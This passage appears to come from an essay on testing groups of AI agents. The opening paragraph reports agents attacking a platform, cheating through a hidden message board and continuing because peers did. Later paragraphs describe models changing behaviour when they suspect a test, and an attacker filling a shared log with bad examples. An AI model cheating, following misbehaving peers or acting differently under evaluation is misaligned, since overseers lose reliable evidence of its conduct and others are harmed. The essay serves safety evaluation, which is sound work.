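Anderson's account of the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, gives this side some support. Some agents reasoned that they should continue because of "peers doing it". But an agent probably found the hidden message board only if it was already looking for a way to cheat. Better tests of single agents might have revealed that tendency before any group formed.

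On the other hand, a company doesn't choose the majorities its deployed agents meet. In the database example, an older model might have filled the log before the new one arrived, or a fault might have made one agent write the same entry a thousand times. An attacker could also fill the log on purpose. The company therefore can't know in advance that its agents will start from an empty log. Because the agents are copies, they will also tend to make the same mistakes at the same time. Anderson argues that this makes agents that turn bad only in certain contexts more dangerous, since whatever triggers one of them is likely to trigger the rest.

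Strength of preference also helps less than the objection implies, because whether a preference persists depends partly on how much the agents follow one another. To measure that, the company would have to show the model a hostile log, which the usual preference test doesn't include.

The amount of testing should depend on what an agent can read. If it sees only its user's messages, testing it alone is enough. If it can read other agents' work, the company should at least test single copies on a range of logs that show other agents behaving badly, which takes perhaps a thousand short answers. Tests with real populations are worth running when many agents will share a system and the damage would be hard to undo.

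In population tests, as in solo tests, a model may behave differently when it notices that it is being tested. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's reviewers judged that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. The system card gives little or no estimate of which way those choices changed, or by how much.

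Wang and colleagues think this is less of a problem for their own experiments, because it is hard to say which of two ordinary tasks is the "right" choice. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the company, because any model that suspects a test can guess that it should ask before deleting records. Preferences that matter for safety are therefore the most exposed to this problem.

### Writing a limited claim

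No study can cover every population, because there are too many group sizes, histories, prompts and mixtures of models. But developers already draw conclusions from solo tests, which don't cover every conversation either. They can say which populations a claim is about.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides a safety argument this way. It makes eight main claims about misalignment, several with a stated likelihood, such as "very unlikely" or "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Misalignment that appears only in some contexts has a separate claim, and the report lists as a limitation that some forms may be "harder to find and more harmful than we expect". None of the eight headings is about groups of agents, and Anderson thinks the report underestimates failures that affect many copies at once, but the same format would suit a claim about a population.

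For the database, with invented results, such a claim could read:

> In groups of 6 to 24 copies of this version of the model, with the listed tools, at least 90% of runs will settle on asking an employee before deleting records. The claim applies when the log starts empty or when up to 75% of its starting entries show deletions without asking. We tested groups of 6 and 24 with four starting logs, and ran each combination 200 times with different wording of the instructions each time. In the worst combination, 192 of 200 runs settled on asking (95% interval 92% to 98%). We claim nothing about logs with a larger share of deletions, larger groups, groups that include other models, or instructions that reward speed. The claim no longer applies if the model or its tools change.

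Someone else could repeat the test and prove this claim wrong, which isn't possible with a statement like "the model prefers to ask". The company can also see from the claim what risk it is accepting. In the worst combination, eight of 200 runs didn't settle on asking, which may be too many for a company that can't restore deleted records.

The limits are only useful if the company can tell when its agents have crossed them. It can pause the agents when more than 75% of recent log entries show an agent deleting something without asking. It can refuse to add a 25th agent until someone has tested larger groups. It would have more trouble noticing if an employee changed the instructions to reward speed, so it should either lock that part of the prompt or test the agents under those instructions too.
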